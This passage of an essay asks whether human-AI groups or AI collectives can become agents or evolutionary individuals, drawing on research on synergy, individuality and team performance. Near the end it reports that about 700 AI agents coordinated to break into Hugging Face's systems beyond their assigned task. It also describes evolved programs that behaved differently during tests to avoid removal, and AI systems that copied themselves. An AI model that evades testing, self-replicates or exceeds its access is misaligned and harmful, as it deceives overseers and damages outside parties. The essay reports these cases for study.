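On many staircases, one switch at the top and another at the bottom control the same light. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, we can't tell from either position alone whether the light is on, but we can from both together. The switches carry 1 bit of synergy, just as Ana and the AI system did, but have no goals. Riedl likewise warns that synergy can arise in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

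Synergy is therefore not enough to make a group an agent, but it might still be necessary. Riedl and Rosas say that behaviour is emergent *only if* there is synergy, and they point out that perfect copies can provide only redundant information. This agrees with our finding that loan panels filled mostly with copies of one model gave us no reason to count the panel as a further agent.

The number game doesn't provide evidence of a goal that belongs only to the group either. Every agent's instructions said that the group should reach the target, and Riedl measured the group's error against that same target. So even a group that passed every test would have been pursuing a goal stated in each member's prompt. Passing would be evidence of joint action, perhaps with an unusual degree of integration.

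### Individuals that carry information forward

The current positions of the staircase switches also carry no information about their positions tomorrow, which depend on who walks past. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. It doesn't need to have a membrane or reproduce. Most worker ants in many species never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts. On this theory, individuality comes in degrees, individuals can contain other individuals, and cultural and technological systems might qualify as individuals.

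Let S be the state of a system now, S′ its next state, and E the current state of its environment. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S), is how much the system's present says about its future.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much it says once we already know the environment.
- Environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment says once we already know the system.

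Suppose that each month the lending office favours either short or long loans, and customer demand also favours one or the other. In the cases below, "random" demand is equally likely to favour either.

| What the office does next month | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches every month by its own routine, whatever the random demand | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows this month's demand, which itself switches every month | 1 | 0 | 0 |
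| Follows this month's demand, which is random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leans short if its current lean matches random demand, and long if not | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last case, we can predict what comes next only from the office and its customers together, so the information is synergy between them. The second case is ambiguous because the office's past and its customers' demand predict its next move equally well. A* counts this information as the office's, but A does not. Krakauer and colleagues regard information that a system shares with its environment as a sign of adaptation, as when an animal's behaviour fits the seasons, but a sceptic could say that this office just does what its customers want.

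Arrangement D raises a different problem. If the office put exactly two thirds of its money into short loans for returning shops every month, that share would have no entropy, and A* and A would both be zero. They would also be zero if the office fully corrected any random disturbance to the share within a month, because this month's share would not help predict next month's. So the better the office maintained its pattern, the harder the pattern would be to find with these measures, unless researchers also recorded the decisions that restored it.

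The theory doesn't determine where the office ends, either. Adding another part to the system never lowers A* or A, so Krakauer and colleagues say that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size. In an earlier version under the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) suggested widening the boundary until adding another part no longer improves prediction. They took a high nC as a sign that we have found only "a collection of poorly integrated components".

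In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) adjusted the organismal score for group size and applied it to simulated species that evolved together. At low mutation rates, groups of five or six species scored higher than single species. Near the mutation rate at which stable populations stopped forming, single species scored highest. An adjusted score can therefore favour a group over its members, but the result can depend on how fast the members change.

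Copies of an AI system make boundaries even harder to draw. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) argues that we can't distinguish two exact copies by their contents. Suppose two branches of the bank receive identical files and get identical answers from AI. We can't tell from the record whether one system serves both branches or each has its own. We could find out by altering the system in one branch and checking whether the answers change in the other. Doubrovinski proves, for grids of cells that update by fixed rules, that systems with identical histories can contain different individuals. Krakauer and colleagues avoid the problem of copies by scoring one candidate at a time, but a bank that wanted to count the agents in its branches would still face it.

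### Whether anyone has measured a mixed group

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured synergy between one person and one AI system, using data from 667 participants. Their main method was item response theory, which estimates people's abilities from which questions they answer correctly. They found that skill at working with AI was distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not when working alone.

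Riedl and Rosas argue that these results reveal synergy in the strict sense. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. On questions that were also hard for the person, neither the person nor the AI had much information about the right answer that the other could duplicate. They conclude that the remaining improvement must come from synergy, and report that a formal decomposition in the same study also found synergy.

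The argument from the AI's failures is inconclusive. A system can get a physics problem wrong and still supply the one formula that the person was missing, so its score when working alone may understate what it contributes. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI merely prompts someone to recall what they already knew. That standard would also count a person and a newspaper as synergistic when a crossword clue reminds the person of a word. Riedl and Rosas add that only the person seems to have adapted in these pairs, as we would expect if the AI was augmenting that person's work.

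Riedl and Rosas report no measurement of this kind for a group of several people and several AI systems. In a lending office, such a measurement would also have to distinguish officers who adjust to one another from officers who all respond to the same monthly review. The record of their decisions might look much the same in both cases.

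## The view that a new individual must reproduce as a unit

The information theory of individuality does not require an individual to reproduce, but many evolutionary biologists do. They count something as an individual only if natural selection can act on it as a whole, which requires it to have offspring that resemble it. In a transition in individuality, separate organisms or parts become one such unit. The biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and AI systems could go through such a transition.

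### How two microbes became one cell

The cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. *The Scientist* dates the change to between one and two billion years ago. According to Rainey's 2023 essay for *Max Planck Research*, the partnership probably began as a loose association, and the two microbes then evolved at each other's expense for a long time. Eventually, either the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Mitochondria still have a small genome, and its genes resemble those of living bacteria.

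Before the merger, a bacterium could thrive even if its partner died. Afterwards, it could leave descendants only if the cell around it reproduced, so selection favoured traits that helped the pair as a whole.

For selection to act on groups as wholes, the groups must vary, reproduce, and pass on the differences that affect how well they reproduce. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions, since they vary and a new colony resembles the one it came from. Human societies also vary, and one may replace another, but a society doesn't leave offspring societies as a hive leaves new hives. Rainey compares the replacement of one society by another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

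It is hard to explain how a group could first come to meet these conditions, because selection among groups can't begin until groups already reproduce. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can at first act as a scaffold, causing groups to meet the conditions. In one example, microbes in a pond form mats around reeds, with a single cell founding each mat. A mat eventually grows too heavy and collapses, and cells from another mat settle on the bare reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from. So the mats have offspring, although the cells have evolved no means of making mats reproduce.

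An experiment in the same paper used two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each survivor to start two new ones, with about 100 cells in each. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grow faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. The mixture survived when they instead kept the yellowest communities.

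So an outside rule can make selection act on a pair, even against the interests of one partner. Based on mathematical models, Rainey expects that the partners would eventually evolve ways of staying together without the rule, but the experiment didn't show this.

### Copying an AI system from parent to child

People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. AI systems on personal devices vary as they learn from different users, but the devices don't have offspring. Rainey points out that copying the devices' contents would be enough. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's devices. A child would then inherit the parents' genes and an AI system shaped by the parents' lives. If the AI's advice about health or finding a partner affected how many children people had, selection would act on the person and the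 AI together.

Families already do a little of this when they hand down a phone with its apps and accounts. Rainey thinks people would depend more and more on the inherited AI, until the law was no longer necessary. One worry is that a government or religious group could serve its own goals by altering what parents pass on.

An obvious objection is that people also hand down hammers. Hammers affect survival, their designs change over time, and people depend on them. Rainey replies that an AI system can learn from its user and respond immediately, which a hammer can hardly do. This is a good reason to expect faster change, but the argument depends mostly on the copying rule. A law that made every family copy and annotate a recipe book could also create a unit of selection, if the recipes affected how many children survived.

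The difference in pace between people and software is a bigger problem. A human generation takes decades, and companies replace AI models far more often. Rainey accepts that devices and operating systems will change quickly, and requires only that children receive what the algorithms have learned. But a new model might use that information quite differently. And if most families use models from the same few companies, their systems will differ only in what they have learned about each family, which may leave little variation for selection to act on.

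### An AI system that persists without offspring

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (PNAS, 2025), Rainey and Hochberg imagine a different case, in which an AI system spread throughout society advises people, mediates between them and learns from them, but does not reproduce. They suggest that, in the extreme case, AI could coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people supplied the bodies, energy and reproduction.

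*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology (2025), lists some early signs. AI already influences whom people meet and what jobs they get, people and AI shape each other, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, which is weaker than a shared reproductive fate because one thing can depend on another without the two reproducing together.

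Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that the comparison with the complex cell is imperfect. Two independent microbes merged to form the cell, whereas people made AI.

### Transitions that begin inside a lineage

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) builds a theory around this difference. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component from within itself, and parents later come to pass that component on to their offspring. The lineage and the component then form a new individual on which selection can act.

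Most of what lineages produce never becomes a new unit of selection. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and language changed human life without creating such a unit. Transmissible cancers come closer. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumour cells have escaped the body they arose in and now spread from animal to animal, evolving as separate lineages. They show that a new lineage can begin inside an organism, but they still harm their hosts. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that had exploited simple groups came to help those groups reproduce, somewhat as egg and sperm cells do for animals. This is the closest precedent Rainey offers, although those cells were close relatives, unlike people and AI.

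Rainey describes three routes by which AI might become part of a new individual:

| Route | How AI changes over time | Does the composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Companies retrain and update it | No |
| Replicating AI | It reproduces and evolves, then forms partnerships with people | Yes, if people become reliably coupled to it |
| Inherited AI | Children receive a version that their parents' use has shaped | Yes |

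The 2025 scenario follows the persistent AI route. Such a system could affect which people have more children, and so help bring about selection on people and AI together. By Rainey's test, however, it would not yet be part of a new individual. It would come closer if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Replicating AI would follow the example of the two microbes, including the conflicts between partners. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict that any of this will happen.

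An AI component of this kind would start out as a tool, and look like one, because people make AI systems, own them and use them for their own purposes. When two microbes merge, both are organisms from the start, and a biologist could in principle follow them as they grew closer. With AI, the decisive change would be in how it passes from one generation to the next, and its everyday work might look the same before and after.

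People might not stay in charge of the new individual, even though they made the AI. Selection would act on the individual as a whole, favouring whichever arrangement reproduced best. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

### Firms with offspring

Businesses vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they don't ordinarily reproduce. *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short conference abstract by Schönfeldt, attributes this to the high cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. AI could lower that cost. If an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of deciding, someone could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it.

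The bank could do this with its lending offices. Each year it might copy the AI system, instructions and records of its most profitable office to start two new ones, and close the least profitable office. The offices would then be in much the same position as the bacteria in the wells. If keeping two thirds of the money in short loans to returning shops, as in arrangement D, happened to raise profits, the pattern could spread from office to office even if nobody at the bank noticed it. Managers would also tend to keep the officers who fitted in with the copied routines.

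Selection would then help explain why the pattern was so common. The comparison with a traffic jam does not explain this, because traffic jams don't reproduce. However, the difference from existing firms may be one of degree. A restaurant chain already copies its menu, manual and training to new branches, and opens more branches of the kind that makes money.

### AI that evolves in its own right

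AI lineages might also evolve without forming any new individual with people. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider this possibility in *Evolvable AI* (2026), which defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

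The main warning in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's research centre, is that imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes that control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Rainey's essay describes a case in which simple self-copying computer programs escaped control without much intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment. Mutants soon evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test and resumed when they returned to the main population.

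The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that evolving AI need not turn selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on which traits selection favours and whether people decide which systems get copied. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even people who breed AI systems can fail, because they can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by breaking into other computers.

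These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, though Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not come from evolution. An evolving lineage would also need heritable differences that affect how many copies survive. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore ask for a measurable standard for deciding when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

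If evolvable AI did come to dominate people, as Szathmáry fears, that would not make people and AI one individual. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, but a rabid dog and the virus are still two organisms with opposed interests.

### Individuals that are not agents, and agents that are not individuals

A mule usually can't have offspring, yet it finds its way home and avoids a path it thinks is dangerous. Banks and courts also pursue purposes without reproducing. List's three conditions for being an agent concern beliefs, goals and action, not reproduction. Requiring a mixed group to reproduce before counting it as an agent would exclude nearly every organisation that anyone has seriously proposed as one.

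The criterion also includes things that are not agents. The yellow communities of bacteria were units of selection, but making them yellow was the researchers' goal, not the communities'. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages using only inherited probabilities of behaving in certain ways, and does not require the systems to reason about their own survival. Selection can act on such lineages whether or not they have goals.

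Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that to be a cognitive individual, a human–AI composite would also need parts that maintain and revise representations together. Suppose a loan officer remembers that a bakery's bad year followed a flood, and corrects the AI system's record. Months later, the record changes how she remembers another customer's case, and she and the system both use what they have learned in planning as well as in lending. Information would then flow both ways, last beyond one exchange, serve several purposes and change when it proved wrong.

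Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from using AI as an external tool to sharing a single system of representations with it. People commonly use AI to organise or retrieve information, and more reciprocal routines are emerging, but Shi rates the strongest level as "not established". Shi also says that evolutionary and cognitive individuality can occur separately, so a composite could reproduce without thinking as a unit, or become better integrated without having offspring.

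Shi's account is closer to an account of agency, since an agent must represent how things are. But its strongest level also requires the shared representations to be integrated with *human* goals. This requirement fits a person whose mind extends into an AI system better than it fits an office with a goal that none of its people hold.

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, propose a definition of agency that fits firms better. They measure agency by how much a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist as an organised whole. A bank that lends badly may collapse, so it scores high whether or not it ever reproduces. Most AI systems score low, because someone can pause, copy or restart them regardless of what they do. This definition may be too strict, since a chess program can pursue a win without its survival depending on the result. But it explains why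 a firm can seem more like an organism than the software it uses does.

Reproduction could still matter to a group agent's history. If selection among offices favoured a pattern of lending over many generations, it could produce routines that maintained the pattern without any member intending it. Those routines might eventually amount to a goal of the office, or they might work more like a heart, which selection shaped to pump blood but which has no beliefs about blood. To find out which, the bank would have to change what the lending pattern achieved and see whether the office adapted, because new offices could inherit the pattern in either case.

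## Whether better joint performance shows that a new agent exists

When a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, this shows only that they combine their abilities well. The pair might still have no goals of its own. People often conclude from such results that the two have become a new agent, because a score is much easier to measure than a goal.

Complementary performance means that a group scores higher than its better member would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) expresses this in terms of error, requiring the team's error to be lower than both the person's and the AI's. If a loan officer is right 80% of the time, an AI system 85%, and the two together 83%, the AI has helped the officer, but their performance is not complementary because the bank would make fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

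### How a pair can beat both its members

Suppose that this officer and this AI system judge whether customers will repay, and that their errors are independent. We can then work out how often each combination occurs:

- both are right: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%
- only the officer is right: 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%
- only the AI is right: 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%
- both are wrong: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

The officer and the AI disagree in 29 cases out of 100, and the AI is right in 17 of those. At least one of them is right in 97 cases out of 100, so the pair scores 97% if the officer always picks the right answer when they disagree. The pair scores 85% if she always follows the AI, and 82.5% if she tosses a coin over each disagreement. To beat the AI, she has to pick the right answer in more than 17 of the 29 disagreements (about 59%).

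Real errors are often not independent. If the officer were wrong whenever the AI was, at least one of them would be right in only 85% of cases, the same as the AI alone, so no way of choosing between their answers could beat the AI. More generally, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proves that methods that combine answers according to each member's confidence can beat the better member only if the members' errors are weakly enough correlated. The proof does not cover discussions that produce new answers, which could in principle let a pair beat the 97%.

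*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out how well a person and an AI must choose between their answers to outperform both members of the pair. Assume that the pair always keeps an answer on which both members agree. The pair gains on the AI each time the person rightly overrules it and loses ground each time she wrongly overrules it. So the pair beats the AI only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. It beats the person only if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where she takes its answer over her own. If both conditions hold, the pair beats both members.

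They applied this to seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In five of the studies, researchers simulated the AI. The last two columns come from adding up the cases that Campagner and colleagues report.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right | Doctors right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
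| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 41% |
| Intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 79% |

Only the last three studies show complementary performance. In the first four, the AI was better than the doctors, and together they scored in between. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people rely too much on a strong AI system to correct its mistakes, but their own figures suggest that the doctors relied on it too little. In all four studies, the doctors kept their first answer in more than two thirds of the disagreements, and they were wrong more often than right when they did.

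### What the experiments have found

Larger reviews show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

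Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different materials. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. They also found losses when people chose between fixed options and gains when people created something open-ended, though the gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

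In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Their review of 420 papers reached much the same conclusions. Working with AI improved people's performance (g = 0.53), but the combination still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because few experiments had tested the AI alone, so it rests on 171 of the 1,955 results. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the review can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

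People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also received feedback on how their decisions had turned out, and with losses when they did not. A loan officer may have to wait years for that feedback.

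Some recent experiments did find complementary performance. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model that drew on a standard planning algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of two alternatives: people using the algorithm without the model, and the model using it without people.

Riedl and Weidmann found gains that go beyond choosing between two answers. Their participants, working alone, correctly answered 55.5% of questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 71% alone, and people working with it did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions that the person and the AI would each probably have got wrong alone, people who were especially good at working with AI scored about 7 percentage points above the most they could have scored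 by always choosing the better of the two answers. The margin of error is wide (0.2 to 13.5 points), but the result suggests that the conversation produced right answers that neither would have reached separately. In an older set of experiments, people received fixed AI advice that they could not reply to. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

Today's models would probably answer many more of these questions without help, so people would have less to add. A pair could therefore stop showing complementary performance merely because the bank bought a better model, even if the officer used it just as skilfully. It would be strange if a group agent could cease to exist that way.

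### Whether a group has a general ability

A group that does well at one task may just happen to suit it. Doing well at many different tasks would be a better reason to credit the group itself. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues found that a single factor predicted over 40% of the variation in groups' performance across a range of tasks. They called it collective intelligence, by analogy with the general factor in individual intelligence tests. Riedl's *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* analysed 22 studies of 1,356 groups and also found such a factor. How the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

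Other researchers are more cautious. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found a correlation of only 0.26 between the factor and groups' performance on other tasks, so the factor accounted for about 7% of the variation in that performance. *High-performing teams* cites evidence that a single factor fits well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but not tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflict. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, went back to the same 22 studies and found strong support for a model with three components: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

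All of these studies tested groups of people, and *Superminds Test* (2026) applies the same approach to societies of AI agents. Testing mixed groups for a general factor would require a similarly varied set of tasks. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that mixed groups beat all-human and all-AI groups in a word-guessing task, and that the people and the AI agents both changed how they searched when they worked together. But it can't show a general factor from only one kind of task.

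Even if mixed groups had a general ability, they might not be agents. A well-equipped kitchen helps its cooks make better soup, bread and cakes, and it would still do so if all the cooks were replaced, but it has no goals.

### What designers count as a good team

People who design mixed teams look at much more than performance. In *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, Dell’Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) started from a questionnaire that organisations use to diagnose problems in human teams. Fifty researchers discussed how well it fitted four examples, including people and robots in a warehouse and a shepherd with dogs, though only fifteen of them then answered it. Dell’Anna and colleagues concluded that a good mixed team should be effective and should also have clear membership, members who depend on one another, the right skills, an important purpose that members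 understand, room for initiative, and shared norms.

Their later paper, *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (2026), examines how people use these seven qualities, which divide into sixteen narrower ones. Task performance is one of the sixteen. Effectiveness also includes whether the team improves over time and whether its members learn and are satisfied. In a competition, 24 teams each wrote one scenario in which a mixed team worked well and one in which it worked badly, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each quality had affected the outcome. In the bad scenarios, how much members depended on one another had the highest average rating, 4.0, while task performance averaged 3.2. The comparison is not quite fair, because task performance is largely the outcome itself rather than a cause of it.

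One participant in the original study remarked that the people in the human–AI examples could do their jobs without the AI, but the AI could do nothing without them. AI agents can now do far more on their own than they could in 2023, so the claim about the AI is out of date. Other participants wondered whether updating an algorithm changes who is on the team, which matters when deciding whether a group has survived the replacement of its members.

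The sixteen qualities don't include having a goal that belongs to the team but to none of its members. One of them, transparency of objectives, even counts against having such a goal. In arrangement D, nobody in the lending office knows about the pattern that the office may be pursuing. If that pattern really were the office's goal, a designer would see it as a fault that nobody knew about it, so the office could be a group agent and still be a bad team.

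### Gains without a goal, and goals without a gain

If two smoke detectors each detect 90% of fires and fail independently, at least one will sound in 99% of fires. This is complementary performance, but the two detectors do not form an agent. Synergy in the informational sense would not show that they do, either. Riedl and Weidmann point out that any pair that succeeds whenever either member would have succeeded has a good deal of it.

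A person and an AI system who together find an answer neither could have found alone differ from smoke detectors, because they exchange information and build on it. But we can still explain their success by what each of them contributed and how they talked. Riedl and Weidmann could explain the gains mainly by the person's skill at working with AI, the AI's own ability and the difficulty of the question. The participants were also trying to answer the questions correctly from the start, so the pair did not need a goal of its own.

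The best argument for the inference is that a group's success sometimes needs explaining, and treating the group as an agent may explain it. If a bank kept finding new ways to get its loans repaid as conditions changed, and no member could have worked them out, we might well describe the bank as pursuing repayment. But the evidence for an agent would then be that the bank adapted, so a bank that adapted just as readily but lost slightly more money would be as good a candidate.

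A group agent can also do worse than its best member. Suppose the most experienced officer judges 90% of applications correctly, and the bank as a whole only 84%, because it gives weight to her less experienced colleagues. The bank might still form judgments, act on them and keep its promises. List's conditions require an agent to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs, but not to have better beliefs than its members. A lower score could sometimes even be a sign of agency, as when the bank loses some accuracy by turning down the officer's good advice to keep an earlier promise to treat similar customers alike.

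Teams of AI agents often do worse than one agent too. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using small language models. The single agent was the most accurate in 13 of 30 comparisons. This is a good reason to use one agent in those cases, but it doesn't show whether any of the teams had a goal.

### What performance data can contribute

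Performance data can still help show who is making the decisions. If the office scores the same as its AI system would alone, and makes the same mistakes, the officers are probably adding nothing, and the arrangement may have become substitution. If the office scores higher than either the AI system or the officers would alone, the bank can check whether the officers are choosing well between answers or helping to produce new ones.

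The data become more informative when people move between offices. If one office's results get worse when an officer leaves, and another's improve when she joins, the advantage was probably hers. If the results stay the same through many such changes, the advantage lies in how the office works. The office might still have only a good procedure, as with the kitchen, but stable results would rule out the simplest explanation in terms of individual talent.

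A bank could also measure performance against goals that it never set. The office in arrangement D might be mediocre at getting loans repaid but very good at keeping to its usual pattern of lending, and someone who looked only at repayments would miss this. As with any goal it ascribes to the office, the bank would have to choose the target first and then test it on new loans. It would learn more if keeping to the pattern by then meant giving something up, because an office that had merely drifted into the pattern would have no reason to make that sacrifice.

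## Whether a collective that nobody designed can become an agent

A bank sets up its lending offices on purpose and tells the staff what the offices are for. Other groups form without anyone planning them, and AI agents have recently begun to form some of their own. An established institution can also end up serving purposes that nobody chose. In either case, there may be no founder to ask or rulebook to consult about what the group wants, or whether it wants anything.

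### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. An emergent capability is something the group can do that no member can do alone. An emergent goal is one that helps us predict what the group does, but not what any single member does. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, which no termite can do alone. Supposing that the colony has the goal of building a mound may also predict its behaviour very well, though it would be unreasonable to suppose that a single termite has that goal.

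A new capability and a new goal can each emerge without the other. Hammond and colleagues imagine connecting three narrow AI systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. That would be a new capability, but the systems could still be pursuing the goal of whoever connected them.

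The paper illustrates emergent goals with hypothetical moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together they steadily shift users' political views. As described, this shift might be just a side effect. It would look more like a goal if the bots found another way to shift users' views after the network blocked the first one.

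In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Simple robots modelled on termites had built large structures without central control, but nothing similar had happened with agents based on language models.

### Conventions that no agent chose

Language models can, however, develop shared conventions without anyone telling them to. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. Yet all the agents in a group came to use the same letter. With three of the four models tested,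 this took no more than about fifteen "population rounds", each made up of many encounters. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first turn. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a version with only two letters. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. But after longer histories, their choices also depended on which letters were involved. For example, agents chose M 85% of the time after a particular pair of failed encounters, but when M and Q were swapped in that history, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until the group favoured one letter. Testing each agent on its first turn would not have revealed this bias.

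Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the game to fourteen models and found that most correctly classified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

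Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models they questioned all answered that they were playing against one partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent also can't tell which letter will win just from knowing the game. This is a good answer, especially about the bias, which differed between models and could not be predicted from a textbook on coordination games.

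But a group can have a convention without having a goal. Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter, and once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that letter. Nothing suggests that the group was trying to preserve its old one. Each agent was trying to match its next partner, which explains both how the convention arose and why it collapsed.

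Agents can also develop norms about how to treat one another. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents talking in ordinary language have developed metanorms, under which they punish those who fail to punish rule-breakers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game in which twelve agents running the same model decide how much to give one another. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o, so the norms depend heavily on the model. The same paper points out that researchers decide what is at stake in such experiments, so the results don't show what agents would care about if left to themselves.

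### The collective of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult test. It meant each to work alone, but some formed a group. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to take part in breaking into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

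In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) draws on an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to describe how the agents organised themselves. The agents developed conventions for identifying themselves, claiming shared resources and avoiding interference. They used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, and called whoever was in charge of something its owner. Some became coordinators or recruiters, while others ran experiments.

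The work also outlasted the agents doing it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one agent that had helped start the collective passed its accumulated work to a successor because its computing budget was running out. The successor assigned many tasks but wanted others to delegate too, and they often did. The successor was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

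Some agents ran experiments that might end their own runs, to get information that would help others. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off. When another agent asked it to honour its commitment, the first agent's reasoning ended with "We'll honor". The request looks like the kind of demand that Gilbert thinks the parties to a joint commitment can make of each other. The first agent's response also contrasts with that of the coding agents that ignored their users' repeated complaints.

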